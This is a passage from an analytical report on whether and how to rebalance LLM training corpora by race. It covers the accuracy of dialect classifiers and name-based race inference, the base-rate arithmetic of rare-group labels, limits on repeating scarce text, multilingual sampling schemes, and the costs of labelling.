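American law varies by state and by type of use, and a developer can be sued even if its purpose is fairness. In 2019 IBM researchers released Diversity in Faces, a set of one million photographs from Flickr, annotated for features such as skin colour. They wanted to make facial recognition fairer, after other researchers had shown that it worked less well on darker-skinned people. Flickr's users had not explicitly agreed to this use, and some of them sued, alleging among other things that IBM had exposed them to more surveillance, stalking and identity theft.

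The lawsuit was about photographs, so it resolves little about race labels on text. But Field and colleagues warn that language researchers could easily repeat the episode by profiling social media users to build more diverse datasets.

The ethical case for labelling is that nobody can correct a gap they have not measured. Researchers had to run a dialect classifier over the text to learn that C4's blocklist disproportionately removed AAL documents. EU lawmakers accept this argument, and in the preamble to the July 2026 regulation they call bias detection and correction a "substantial public interest" because it protects people from discrimination.

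One objection to labelling is that classifiers make mistakes. If a classifier marks a Black novelist as White, a developer who is reducing the White share to better represent Black writers may cut the novelist's work. Even correct labels carry a risk, because a file that links millions of writers to their race would be useful to a police force or a harasser, whatever the developer meant it for. Field and colleagues note that critics of demographic prediction tools point to the history of using technology to police racial minorities. They add that some communities may not want language researchers to use their data at all, and that fixed categories can make racial divisions look natural.

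These objections apply much more strongly to labelling a whole corpus than to measuring bias. To find out whether a model serves Black users worse, a developer can recruit volunteers, ask how they identify and get their consent, whereas stratifying a corpus by its authors' race means guessing the race of millions of people without asking them. Labelling only the language variety and discarding authors' names would avoid much of the profiling risk. This would suit a developer who wants to serve AAL speakers better, but it would not show how texts in standard English portray Black people.

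## How accurately can web text be labelled by race?

No published method appears to label ordinary web pages by race reliably. The methods that work fairly well need a person's name, and often an address, which crawled pages seldom include. A dialect classifier needs only the text of the page, but in the main human check on web text, fewer than half of the documents that scored as African American Language (AAL) contained recognisable features of AAL.

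### Scoring the dialect of a text

The classifier used in that check comes from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They had no tweets labelled by dialect, so they used location as a clue. They started with 59.2 million public tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States sent in 2013 with coordinates attached. For each tweet, they looked up the percentages of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census block group, an area of usually 600 to 3,000 residents. They then averaged these percentages over each person's tweets.

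Next they fitted a statistical model with four vocabularies, one for each group. They assumed that every word in a tweet comes from one of the four, and that people use each vocabulary roughly in proportion to that group's share of the population in the places they tweet from. Words common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods and rare elsewhere went into the African American vocabulary. The spelling "talmbout", for "talking about", was 810 times as likely there as in the other vocabularies.

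To score a new text, the classifier ignores location and looks only at the words. For the word $w_t$ at position $t$, it estimates the probability $q_t(k)$ that the word came from vocabulary $k$:

$$q_t(k) \propto (N_{-t,k} + \alpha)\,\phi_{k,w_t}$$

Here $\phi_{k,w_t}$ is how common the word is in vocabulary $k$, $N_{-t,k}$ is the number of other words in the text that the classifier currently attributes to $k$, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. The text's score for a group is the average of $q_t(k)$ over the text's words. An AAL score of 0.7 therefore means that the classifier attributes about 70 per cent of the words to the African American vocabulary, not that the text has a 70 per cent chance of being AAL.

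The formula does not use word order, although much of what distinguishes AAL is grammar. Every word in "he be working", which describes a habit, is ordinary English. The constant $\alpha$ is also the same for all four groups, so the classifier does not adjust for how rare AAL is in the text it scores.

On Twitter, the scores track the dialect. Blodgett and colleagues searched for three AAL constructions, including the habitual "be", and found them 9 to 14 times as often in tweets from high-scoring users as in tweets from users whose words matched the White vocabulary. But the constructions were most common in tweets scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 and became less common above that. The researchers suggest this is partly because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter.

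The classifier is much less useful for other groups. Foreign words of all kinds ended up in the "Asian" vocabulary, and people's use of it had a correlation of only 0.29 with the Asian share of their neighbourhoods, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three groups. Blodgett and colleagues released collections of tweets only for the African American and White vocabularies. A developer would need another tool to fill an Asian stratum. The classifier has no vocabulary for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders.

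### Inferring race from names and addresses

Lenders, health researchers and political scientists often need to estimate race from records that do not state it. The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with a place of residence. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, give the formula for the probability that a person with surname $s$ living in area $g$ belongs to group $r$:

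$$P(r \mid g,s) = \frac{P(r \mid g)\,P(r \mid s)/P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid g)\,P(r' \mid s)/P(r')}$$

$P(r \mid g)$ is the group's share of the area's residents, $P(r \mid s)$ its share of people with the surname, and $P(r)$ its share of the country. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. This is not quite true, since Chinese and Vietnamese Americans, for example, tend to have different surnames and live in different places.

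The racial estimate for someone named Lee can depend heavily on their address. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports that 43.8 per cent of people named Lee in the 2010 census were Asian, 37.3 per cent White, 16.9 per cent Black and 2 per cent Hispanic. If a Ms Lee lives in an area that is 60 per cent Black, 30 per cent White, 5 per cent Asian and 5 per cent Hispanic, the formula, using national shares from the same source, gives a 57 per cent probability that she is Black, 31 per cent that she is Asian and 12 per cent that she is White. In an area that is 90 per cent White, 4 per cent Hispanic, 3 per cent Black and 3 per cent Asian, the probability that she is White rises to 62 per cent and the probability that she is Black falls to 5 per cent.

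If a website gave only the name Lee, a developer would have only the surname figures to go on. Many sites give no name at all. Blodgett and colleagues considered inferring Twitter users' race from their names but noted that many of the names were obviously not real.

Published error rates vary widely between groups. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) tested BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race. Each sample had 10,000 voters, 2,500 from each of four groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that BISG identified correctly from surname and county, next to the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that also saw first names.

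| Group | BISG, Florida | Gemini, Florida | BISG, North Carolina | Gemini, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8 | 88.4 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| Black | 48.8 | 81.7 | 53.1 | 80.0 |
| Hispanic | 88.8 | 92.3 | 77.0 | 84.9 |
| Asian | 48.5 | 72.8 | 60.5 | 84.5 |

BISG missed about half of the Black voters, mainly because Black and White Americans share many surnames. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95 for BISG in the same four groups, which is compatible with these errors because concordance measures how well BISG ranks people rather than how accurately it labels them. A concordance of 0.93 for Black borrowers means that if one picks a Black and a non-Black borrower at random, BISG gives the Black borrower the higher probability of being Black 93 per cent of the time. A Black voter with a 45 per cent probability of being Black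 and a 50 per cent probability of being White ranks far above most White voters, but a developer who picks the most likely group will label that voter White.

Labels tend to be less accurate for smaller groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of existing datasets in which more than 80 per cent of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native were mislabelled. The labels came from several methods, including statistical inference.

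BISG also depends on the surname appearing in the census tables. The latest release, from April 2026, covers 156,620 surnames and about 90 per cent of the population. For everyone else, BISG uses the racial make-up of the area. Dasanaike and Imai found that the census tables lacked the surnames of 16 to 18 per cent of Asian voters and 10 to 12 per cent of Hispanic voters, compared with 6 to 11 per cent of White voters. Their method estimates race from a name's resemblance to listed names. It improved predictions for these voters, and the improvement was largest when it used the full name.

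Scientific articles are among the easiest texts to label this way because they list their authors. But Kozlowski and colleagues found that more than 770,000 articles had a first author whose surname was missing from the census list.

### Asking a language model

A language model can predict a person's race from a name without census tables because its training data includes many names alongside people's ethnicities. In Dasanaike's Florida test, Gemini's overall accuracy was 83.8 per cent with full name and county, against 68.2 per cent for BISG. Part of the gap came from using the full name, since Gemini scored 76.0 per cent with only surname and county.

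Removing the county but keeping the full name barely lowered Gemini's score, which was still 82.8 per cent. For web text this is the most promising result of the name-based research, because a signed article usually gives a full name and seldom an address. Labelling by name would still cover only signed pages, and the results depend on the model. GPT-4.1-mini, given name and county, correctly identified 48.9 per cent of Florida's Black voters, the same as BISG.

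A language model could also check the page's text for AAL. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested this on 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAL speakers. The models had to detect five grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "she fun". Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning found 98 per cent of the cases, and 85 per cent of its detections were right. For Gemini without reasoning and for GPT-4.1 mini, only about 50 to 60 per cent of detections were right.

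De Timmerman and colleagues used small models from 2025, so newer ones may well do better. But their test was much easier than labelling a web crawl, because 63 of the 100 excerpts contained at least one of the features. They asked about each feature separately and repeated each question five times, which makes 25 queries per excerpt. At that rate, the 365 million documents in the C4 corpus would take about 9 billion queries. A developer could use less compute by training a small classifier on the large model's answers. Dasanaike did this for names, and the resulting small models were more accurate than BISG.

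### What authors say about themselves

The most trustworthy label is the author's own statement. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl. They trained a model to find phrases in which people describe themselves, such as "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". It found at least one social role on 77.7 per cent of individuals' pages. Another program linked 63.2 per cent of all sites to a country.

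Lucy and colleagues did not try to extract race because they thought the risk of labelling someone wrongly was too high. People also state their race less often on these pages, and about three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, which have no race. A developer could still use the method to find the few writers who mention their race, but they would be an unusual sample. Someone who writes about being Black is more likely to mention it than a Black accountant whose website is about tax.

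### The test on twelve corpora

In the largest test of labelling on actual training data, Deas and colleagues ran the Twitter-based dialect classifier over 12 open corpora. They counted a document as AAL if AAL had the highest of its four scores. They scanned eight corpora in full and took a 250-gigabyte sample from each of the four largest.

The reported AAL share was below 0.2 per cent in every corpus. It was lowest in FineWeb-Edu, at 0.0009 per cent, or about one document in 110,000. This corpus keeps only educational text, and Deas and colleagues included it as a baseline. The share was 0.007 per cent in the first RedPajama corpus, 0.03 per cent in OpenWebText, and 0.12 per cent in both RefinedWeb and Dolma. It was highest in RedPajama-v2, which had relatively little filtering, at 0.18 per cent. That last figure is uncertain, because its margin of error is 0.09 percentage points and the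 count printed beside it, 684,099 documents in a sample of 176 million, works out at 0.39 per cent.

To check the labels, three AAL speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 documents from two versions of C4 and judged whether each contained identifiable features of AAL. Their judgments agreed fairly well. The share of documents they judged to contain AAL features fell as the classifier's score rose, so the scores did not work as probabilities.

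| AAL score | Documents in C4 | Share with AAL features, according to annotators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9 |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0 |

The likely reason is that the classifier averages over words. A document can score 0.9 only if the classifier attributes hardly any of its words to another group. A real conversation or blog post in AAL is full of everyday words that all English speakers use, and some of these lower the score. A page of rappers' names and search terms has few such words. Deas and colleagues found that many of the wrongly labelled documents were lists of this kind, with names such as Lil Wayne and no AAL grammar. The same decline at high scores had already appeared in the original tweets, and web pages are much longer and more varied than tweets.

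The annotators' sample was designed to overrepresent high-scoring documents. Three-quarters were meant to come from the bands above 0.7, which hold only 9 per cent of the documents in the table. After weighting each band by its size, an estimated 42 per cent or so of the documents scoring at least 0.5 had AAL features (the positive predictive value). This estimate depends mostly on the lowest band, which supplied only about a hundred of the annotated documents, so the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

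The table covers only 60,204 of the 280,604 documents in C4 that the classifier labelled as AAL. The other 220,000 or so must have scored below 0.5, and the published bands give no accuracy for them. The annotators also didn't read documents that the classifier had rejected, so nobody knows how much AAL it missed. The real share of AAL in these corpora could therefore be lower or higher than reported.

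### Why rare groups attract so many wrong labels

Even a much better classifier would struggle, because AAL is so rare in these corpora. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a corpus is AAL, and that a classifier finds 90 per cent of it (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 99 per cent of everything else (its specificity). In a million documents, 1,000 are AAL and the classifier finds 900 of them. It also wrongly labels 1 per cent of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 documents. The positive predictive value is then

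$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8.3\%$$

More than nine in ten of the documents labelled AAL are not AAL. The classifier would have to correctly reject 99.91 per cent of non-AAL documents for half of the documents it labels AAL to be AAL, and 99.99 per cent for that share to reach 90 per cent.

*Operationalizing racialized exposures in historical research on anti-Asian racism and health* used surname lists to identify five Asian groups in US censuses from 1920 to 1940. Every list had a specificity above 99 per cent, but of the people the Filipino list picked out in 1920, only 13 per cent were Filipino according to the census. The equivalent figure was 16 to 23 per cent for the Korean list and at least 94 per cent for the Japanese list, which had more distinctive names and covered a larger group.

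The Twitter-based classifier is far more selective than the hypothetical one. It labelled fewer than one in a thousand C4 documents as AAL, so its specificity there must be above 99.9 per cent. Even so, most of the higher-scoring documents that annotators checked were mislabelled.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. If a grammatical feature appears in 20 of 100 interview excerpts, the best results in De Timmerman and colleagues' test imply false detections in about 4 per cent of the excerpts without it. At that rate, only about 2 per cent of detections would be right in a corpus where one document in 1,000 has the feature. The real figure would probably be higher, because the false detections in the test came from interviews full of AAL, and most web pages are in standard English.

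Upsampling multiplies these errors. Suppose the developer of the million-document corpus wants AAL to supply 12.05 per cent of the training text, matching the Black share of the US population. The classifier has labelled 10,890 documents as AAL, so the developer trains on each of them about 12.4 times. Text labelled AAL now makes up 12.05 per cent of the mix, but real AAL has risen only from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The other 11 per cent is repeated text with the wrong label, and if much of it is lists of search terms, the upsampling has mostly trained the model to predict spam.

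### Ways to repair the labels

The usual way to reduce false matches is to raise the threshold. Many studies that use the Twitter-based classifier accept only scores of at least 0.8. In C4, this leaves 1,042 of 365 million documents. Going by the annotators' judgements, only about 310 of these contain AAL. A higher threshold therefore removes most of the real AAL and makes the rest of the stratum less accurate.

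When race is inferred from names, a high probability threshold can distort the racial balance that the developer is trying to correct. Kozlowski and colleagues tried accepting only authors whose names indicated one race with at least 90 per cent probability. Every version of the method severely under-counted Black authors. Distinctive surnames such as Washington, whose bearers are 91.6 per cent Black, meet the threshold, but most Black Americans share their surnames with many White Americans.

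Human checking is more promising, at least for the labelled documents. Deas and colleagues paid their annotators $22.50 an hour. At that rate and one minute per document, checking all 280,604 labelled documents in C4 would cost about $105,000, which a large developer could easily afford. If 0.18 per cent of RedPajama-v2's 20.8 billion documents were labelled, checking them would cost about $14 million. Finding the AAL that the classifier missed is harder. At a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, someone would have to read 10,000 random documents to find about ten.

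A language model could do much of the reading. AAL is common enough among the documents the classifier has already picked out that the base-rate problem largely disappears. If 42 per cent of them are AAL and the language model performs as well as the best one did on interviews, more than 90 per cent of the documents it keeps would actually be AAL. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on web text, where a model that does well on transcripts might mistake lists of rap titles for AAL.

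Statisticians who work with BISG prefer to keep the probabilities rather than choose one label per person. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* states that the method was never designed to assign race to individual records. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) show why, using Florida's voter file. Assigning each voter their most likely race overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the White share by only 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

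These soft labels would help a developer measure a corpus if the probabilities are accurate. The dialect scores are not accurate, since fewer than a quarter of the documents scoring above 0.9 were AAL. A developer could correct them with a human audit, for example by treating every document in the top band as 23 per cent likely to be AAL. But soft labels do not help much with choosing what to train on. If a blog post in AAL and a list of rappers both have a probability of 0.4, the developer can only raise or lower their weights together.

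The remaining option is to label whole sources. Deas and colleagues recommend choosing sources carefully, with the involvement of AAL speakers, and suggest that sources may affect AAL's representation more than filters do. One suitable source is the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a public collection of more than 220 interviews with AAL speakers from several parts of the United States. The researchers who recorded the interviews knew who was speaking, so race does not have to be inferred from the text. Labelling a Black newspaper this way is less exact, because it may also print agency reports and advertisements by people of any race.

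Sources with such reliable labels tend to be small. De Timmerman and colleagues drew their excerpts from 48 of the interviews, which total 354,412 tokens, about the length of three or four novels.

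## How much text would proportional or equal representation need?

African American Language (AAL) is so rare in web corpora that a quota based on population would require either heavy repetition or much more text. Black people make up roughly 13 per cent of the US population. To give AAL the same share of the C4 corpus, a developer would have to train on each AAL document about 194 times for every pass over the rest. In most recent experiments, repeating scarce text stops helping after between four and twenty passes.

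### The arithmetic for C4

Deas and colleagues counted 280,604 AAL documents among C4's 365 million. Call that number $a$ and the number of other documents $b$, so that $b/a$ is about 1,300. If a developer uses every AAL document $k$ times for each use of the others, AAL's share of the training mix is $s = ka/(ka+b)$. The upsampling factor is therefore

$$k = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{b}{a}$$

For a 13 per cent share, the factor is 0.149 × 1,300, or about 194. Equal allocation among five groups raises the share to 20 per cent and the factor to about 325. The census figure of 12.05 per cent, which leaves out Black Hispanic residents, gives a factor of 178.

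A developer who did not want to repeat any text could reach 13 per cent by discarding other text instead, which would leave about 2.2 million documents, or 0.6 per cent of the corpus.

The same formula gives very different answers for other corpora:

| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL | Factor for 13% | Factor for 20% | Documents left if the developer discards text to reach 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
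| Dolma | 3,119,429 | 120 | 200 | 24 million |
| C4 without its blocklist | 447,032 | 132 | 221 | 3.4 million |
| C4 | 280,604 | 194 | 325 | 2.2 million |
| RedPajama (first version) | 63,189 | 2,300 | 3,800 | 490,000 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 15,907 | 17,000 | 28,000 | 120,000 |

Restoring the documents that the blocklist removed would cut C4's factor by about a third without any new writing.

All these figures are based on AAL, which is only one way to define the group and a narrow stand-in for Black authorship. Nobody knows what share of C4 was written by Black authors. If it were 5 per cent, sampling by author would mean upweighting their text by a factor of less than three to reach 13 per cent.

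Labelling errors could raise or lower the AAL factor. If only 42 per cent of the labelled documents contain AAL, as the annotators' judgements suggested for the higher-scoring ones, the developer would have to repeat those that do about 460 times. If the classifier missed as much AAL as it found, and the developer could recover it, the factor would fall to 97. The factor also depends on document length. In RedPajama-v2, high-scoring AAL documents were about a third shorter than those in White Mainstream English. If the same holds in C4, making AAL 13 per cent of the words rather than the documents would take a factor of about 300.

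### How often can a model reuse the same text?

A model learns patterns that help it predict similar text on its first pass through a document, but increasingly memorises the document on later passes. Eventually its predictions on new text get worse, which is called overfitting. Researchers track this with held-out loss, the average prediction error on text kept out of training.

For several years the usual rule of thumb was to limit repetition to four passes over the data. It came from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who repeated whole corpora. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found almost no loss of quality up to about four passes, useful gains until roughly 16 and none after about 40. With a cap of four passes, AAL would make up only 0.3 per cent of C4.

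In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts), the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes.

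Those models trained on repeated copies of all their data, whereas a racial quota would repeat only a small part of the mix. Sedova and colleagues studied that case in more than 2,000 training runs. They mixed a limited supply of German, mathematics or other scarce text with abundant general text, and found that models could train on the scarce part 15 to 20 times. The fresh general text seems to delay overfitting. Twenty passes would bring AAL to 1.5 per cent of C4.

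They describe the diminishing returns with a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth. If a model passes $r$ times over $D$ unique tokens, the equivalent amount of fresh text is

$$D\left[1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

where $r_1$ is a constant fitted to the experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that $r_1$ is 10. Four passes are then worth 3.6 times the unique text, 20 passes are worth 9.5 times, and 194 passes are worth 11 times. Nearly all of the last 174 passes would be wasted.

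A developer can still reach 13 per cent within 20 passes by training on less of everything else, but the whole run could then use only about 43 million documents, or 12 per cent of C4. With four passes, the limit would be 2.4 per cent of C4. A fixed percentage therefore works poorly for long training runs. With 50 million tokens of German, the share that gave the best German predictions was 9.5 per cent for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9 per cent for one with 539 million. The larger model trained on far more text in total, so about 20 passes over the German made up a smaller share of it.

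Other experiments put the limit on repetition lower. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026), scarce text made up 80 per cent of training. The 520-million-parameter models did best with 8 passes over medical text and 12 over court decisions, while smaller models did best with more. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that a repetition count of about five worked best for mathematics, and lower counts worked best for Wikipedia, code and medical text. When the training text increased in step with model size, the best count was slightly higher for larger models.

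It is uncertain where AAL would fall in this range. Li and colleagues found that harder-to-predict text can be repeated fewer times. Yang's tests showed that AAL is harder for base models to predict than Standard English, which suggests a low limit on repeating it. But in Chai and Xiong's experiments, repetition did the most harm with computer code, the most predictable source, and little harm with books. None of these studies repeated a dialect of a language the model was already learning.

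Very heavy repetition can also damage what the model learns from the rest of the corpus. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 90 per cent of the training tokens came from documents used once and 10 per cent from a small pool of documents repeated up to 20,000 times. The damage was worst at intermediate counts, around 100 to 155 repeats for the largest model, which had 344 million parameters. At that point, the model predicted new text only as well as one trained without repetition on two-thirds of the computing power.

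This is the closest published test of a 194-fold quota, and its numbers are worryingly similar to the quota's. The match is imperfect because the most harmful pool held about 4.5 million tokens, while C4's AAL documents would hold around 140 million, assuming 500 tokens per document. In larger models, the damage peaked with a larger pool repeated fewer times, but the researchers warn against extrapolating that trend to very large models.

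Some techniques keep repeated text useful for more passes. Chai and Xiong found that spreading repeats across the training run matters a great deal, and that splitting words into different fragments on each pass removed about three-quarters of the extra loss between 4 and 16 passes. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its method of hiding random parts of the input is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Gains of this size would help a developer who needs twice as much AAL, but not one who needs ten or a hundred times as much.

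### How multilingual models share out scarce text

Developers of multilingual models have dealt with the same shortage for years. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, report that a web corpus called mC4 held over 92,000 times as much English as Yoruba. The usual solution is tempered sampling, a compromise between proportional and equal shares. If language $i$ has $n_i$ documents, its share of the training mix is

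$$q_i = \frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

An exponent $\alpha$ of 1 keeps the corpus's proportions, and 0 gives every language the same share. An exponent of 0.5 gives the square-root rule that survey statisticians use. The table applies the formula to C4, split into two groups, AAL and all other text.

| Exponent | Upsampling factor for AAL | AAL share of the mix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
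| 0.7 | 9 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 151 | 10.4 |
| 0 | 1,300 | 50 |

The choice of exponent therefore matters a great deal, but the best-known precedent is unclear. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, reported that 0.3 worked best overall for XLM-R, a model for 100 languages. But according to *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022), the team actually trained XLM-R with 0.7. Researchers still use 0.3, for example in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which covers up to 200 languages.

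An exponent of 0.3 can cause the same repetition problem. Chung and colleagues calculate that, with a budget of a trillion tokens, it would repeat the text in mC4's smallest languages more than 100 times. When they trained models this heavily on Yoruba, the largest model clearly overfit, while a smaller one showed no visible overfitting.

Their alternative, UniMax, limits the number of passes directly. It works through the languages from smallest to largest, allotting each an equal share of the remaining training budget. If that share would take more than, say, four passes, the language gets four passes and the leftover budget goes to the languages still to come. UniMax did better than tempered sampling on their multilingual tests at every model size. Applied to C4 with the same cap, it would give AAL 0.3 per cent.

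Equal shares do not always help the groups with the least text. Sedova and colleagues mixed general web text with two limited sources, Wikipedia and scientific papers. When both sources were very small, shares proportional to their size gave better average predictions than equal shares. Equal shares did better only when both sources were plentiful. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), which describes a speech model for Chinese dialects, also warns that equal shares can make a model overfit the smallest collections, and uses tempered sampling instead.

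The languages with the most text may also lose out. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports that tempered sampling and UniMax both helped the smaller languages in a 12-language model but hurt English and Russian. Those two languages were the developers' priorities, so they kept proportional sampling.

A group may not need a large share if it has enough text in absolute terms. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, held the text in 29 other languages at 90 billion tokens while adding more and more English. The other languages' share fell to 40 per cent with little effect on how well the model predicted them. But Li and colleagues cite evidence that models learn some fact-heavy material only once its share of the mix passes a threshold. Foroutan and colleagues also trained models on up to 400 languages,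 many of which must have had shares as small as AAL's. They found that English did not suffer from the extra languages, but this does not show that a share of 0.08 per cent is enough for a small language.

### Finding or making more text

Without repetition, a 13 per cent share of C4 would require about 54 million AAL documents, and the corpus has about 0.3 million. If the model can use each document 20 times, 2.7 million would be enough, which is still almost ten times the present supply.

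The most trustworthy new text would come from AAL speakers who agree to provide it. Recorded interviews have another advantage, since 11 of the 16 automatic filters that Deas and colleagues tested favoured them over song lyrics and tweets. But the 48 interviews that De Timmerman and colleagues used average only about 7,400 tokens each. At 500 tokens per document, it would take about 165,000 such interviews to supply the missing 2.4 million documents. Paying every speaker for one hour at $22.50, the rate Deas and colleagues paid their annotators, would cost $3.7 million, not including interviewers and transcription. A large developer could afford that, but recruiting so many people would be a project on the scale of a national survey.

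Consent matters as much as the amount of text. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAL without involving the communities who speak it could increase privacy risks and spread caricatures of the dialect. A developer could let these communities decide which recordings to share, but some would presumably refuse.

Licensed archives could supply text faster. For example, a hypothetical weekly Black newspaper that printed 100 articles an issue for a century would have published 520,000 articles, and five such papers would nearly match the 2.7 million documents. Most of those articles would be in standard English, so they would fill a quota based on author or audience, but not one based on AAL. Scanned newspapers also contain text-recognition errors, and older ones reflect the language of their time.

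A developer could also have an existing model write or rephrase text in AAL. Sedova and colleagues mention earlier projects that trained models on synthetic textbooks and rephrased web pages instead of repeating scarce data. A developer could generate enough text this way, since even at an assumed price of a dollar per million tokens, reaching 13 per cent of C4 with synthetic AAL and no repeats would cost about $27,000.

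Synthetic AAL may not be authentic, because the model would write the AAL it had learned from the web. Annotators thought that 51 per cent of the C4 documents in which they found AAL features were probably not written by a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to have a human author at all. Synthetic text based on such examples could fill the quota with copies of inauthentic AAL. AAL speakers would have to check samples of the synthetic text, and the developer would need some genuine AAL to compare it with.

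### The computing bill for labels

Labelling a web-scale corpus is cheap compared with training a model. Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a small classifier with 110 million parameters that reads the first 500 tokens of each document needs about 110 billion operations per document. A graphics processor that sustains 200 trillion operations a second and rents for $3 an hour could label all of C4 in 56 hours for less than $200. The 20.8 billion documents in RedPajama-v2 would take about 3,200 hours and cost $9,500.

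A much larger model would probably make fewer mistakes but cost far more. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 2 million processor-hours, or $6 million, to process RedPajama-v2. If it checked only the documents picked out by the small classifier, and these were 0.18 per cent of the corpus, its work would cost about $11,000 and the whole job about $20,000, compared with about $14 million for human checkers.

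These estimates leave out storage, data transfer and staff, and real processors often run less efficiently than assumed. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, the main obstacle to labelling would still be the cheap classifier's errors, including the AAL it misses and so never passes to the larger model.

### Race crossed with gender, age and region

Crossing race with gender doubles the eight census groups to 16 strata. Adding six age bands and four regions raises the total to 384 strata (8 × 2 × 6 × 4).

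The available text soon runs out. C4's AAL documents would average about 5,800 for each of the 48 strata for Black authors, but the strata for older people would have fewer because older people write less online. If Black women over 65 in the Midwest had written 50 of the documents, giving their stratum an equal share (1/384) of a corpus the size of C4 would mean using each document about 19,000 times.

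Every extra characteristic also needs its own label. If a program identified each of four characteristics correctly 80 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would put only 41 per cent of documents in the right stratum.

Survey statisticians often avoid tiny strata by raking, which means adjusting the weights until the totals for each characteristic match the population, without matching every combination. For a corpus, this would replace 384 targets with 20. But the totals for women and for Black authors could both be right while Black women remained under-represented, which is the problem that crossing the categories was supposed to solve.

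### Balancing by topic instead

Developers can balance a corpus by dividing it into groups of similar documents, without labelling anyone. *Balancing Web Data Distributions*, a newsletter article, describes how Huy Vo and colleagues did this. They converted each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used the k-means algorithm to sort similar documents into 10 million clusters.

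Drawing equally from those clusters would still have over-represented common kinds of page, because each common kind is spread across many clusters. In the equivalent test on web images, about 300 of 10,000 clusters corresponded to screenshots of websites. Vo and colleagues therefore grouped the clusters into larger ones, four times over, to build a hierarchy from narrow subjects to broad ones. They divided the sample among the broad clusters, then divided each broad cluster's share among the narrower clusters within it.

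A model with 7 billion parameters scored 40.1 per cent on a set of science questions when trained on 210 billion tokens of the balanced text, and 35.5 per cent when trained on unbalanced text. On a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 0.8 points higher with the balanced text.

Some developers already use the term "stratified sampling" when the strata are not groups of people. *Stratified LLM Subsets*, by the Hugging Face user AmanPriyanshu, offers training sets of up to a million examples whose strata are k-means clusters. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a model as trained on a stratified corpus without having considered race.

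If everyday AAL forms small clusters of its own, sampling equally from each cluster will raise its share, though only by accident. But the clusters mainly reflect topic, so a Black blogger's post on gardening will probably be grouped with other gardening posts, and its share will rise or fall with theirs. If the AAL that clusters together is mostly hip hop lyrics, balancing will add lyrics. The newsletter reports no measurements for any racial group or dialect. To find out how AAL's share changed, a developer would have to run a dialect classifier on the corpus before and after balancing, and the classifier would mislabel some of the text.

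## What does rebalancing do to data quality and coverage?

To give a small group a larger share of the training text, a developer has to keep pages that quality filters would normally reject, repeat the few that pass, or discard text from other groups. Keeping rejected pages does not always lower quality, because filters mostly measure how closely a page resembles sources the developer has already chosen. A page in African American Language (AAL) can score badly because of its dialect, its subject, or its poor quality.

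### How filters decide what is good

The simplest filters are fixed rules. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules used to build the C4 corpus. C4's makers dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark or had fewer than three words, and pages with fewer than five sentences. These rules suit articles better than chat, where people often leave out full stops. The rules and other cleaning steps cut 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million.

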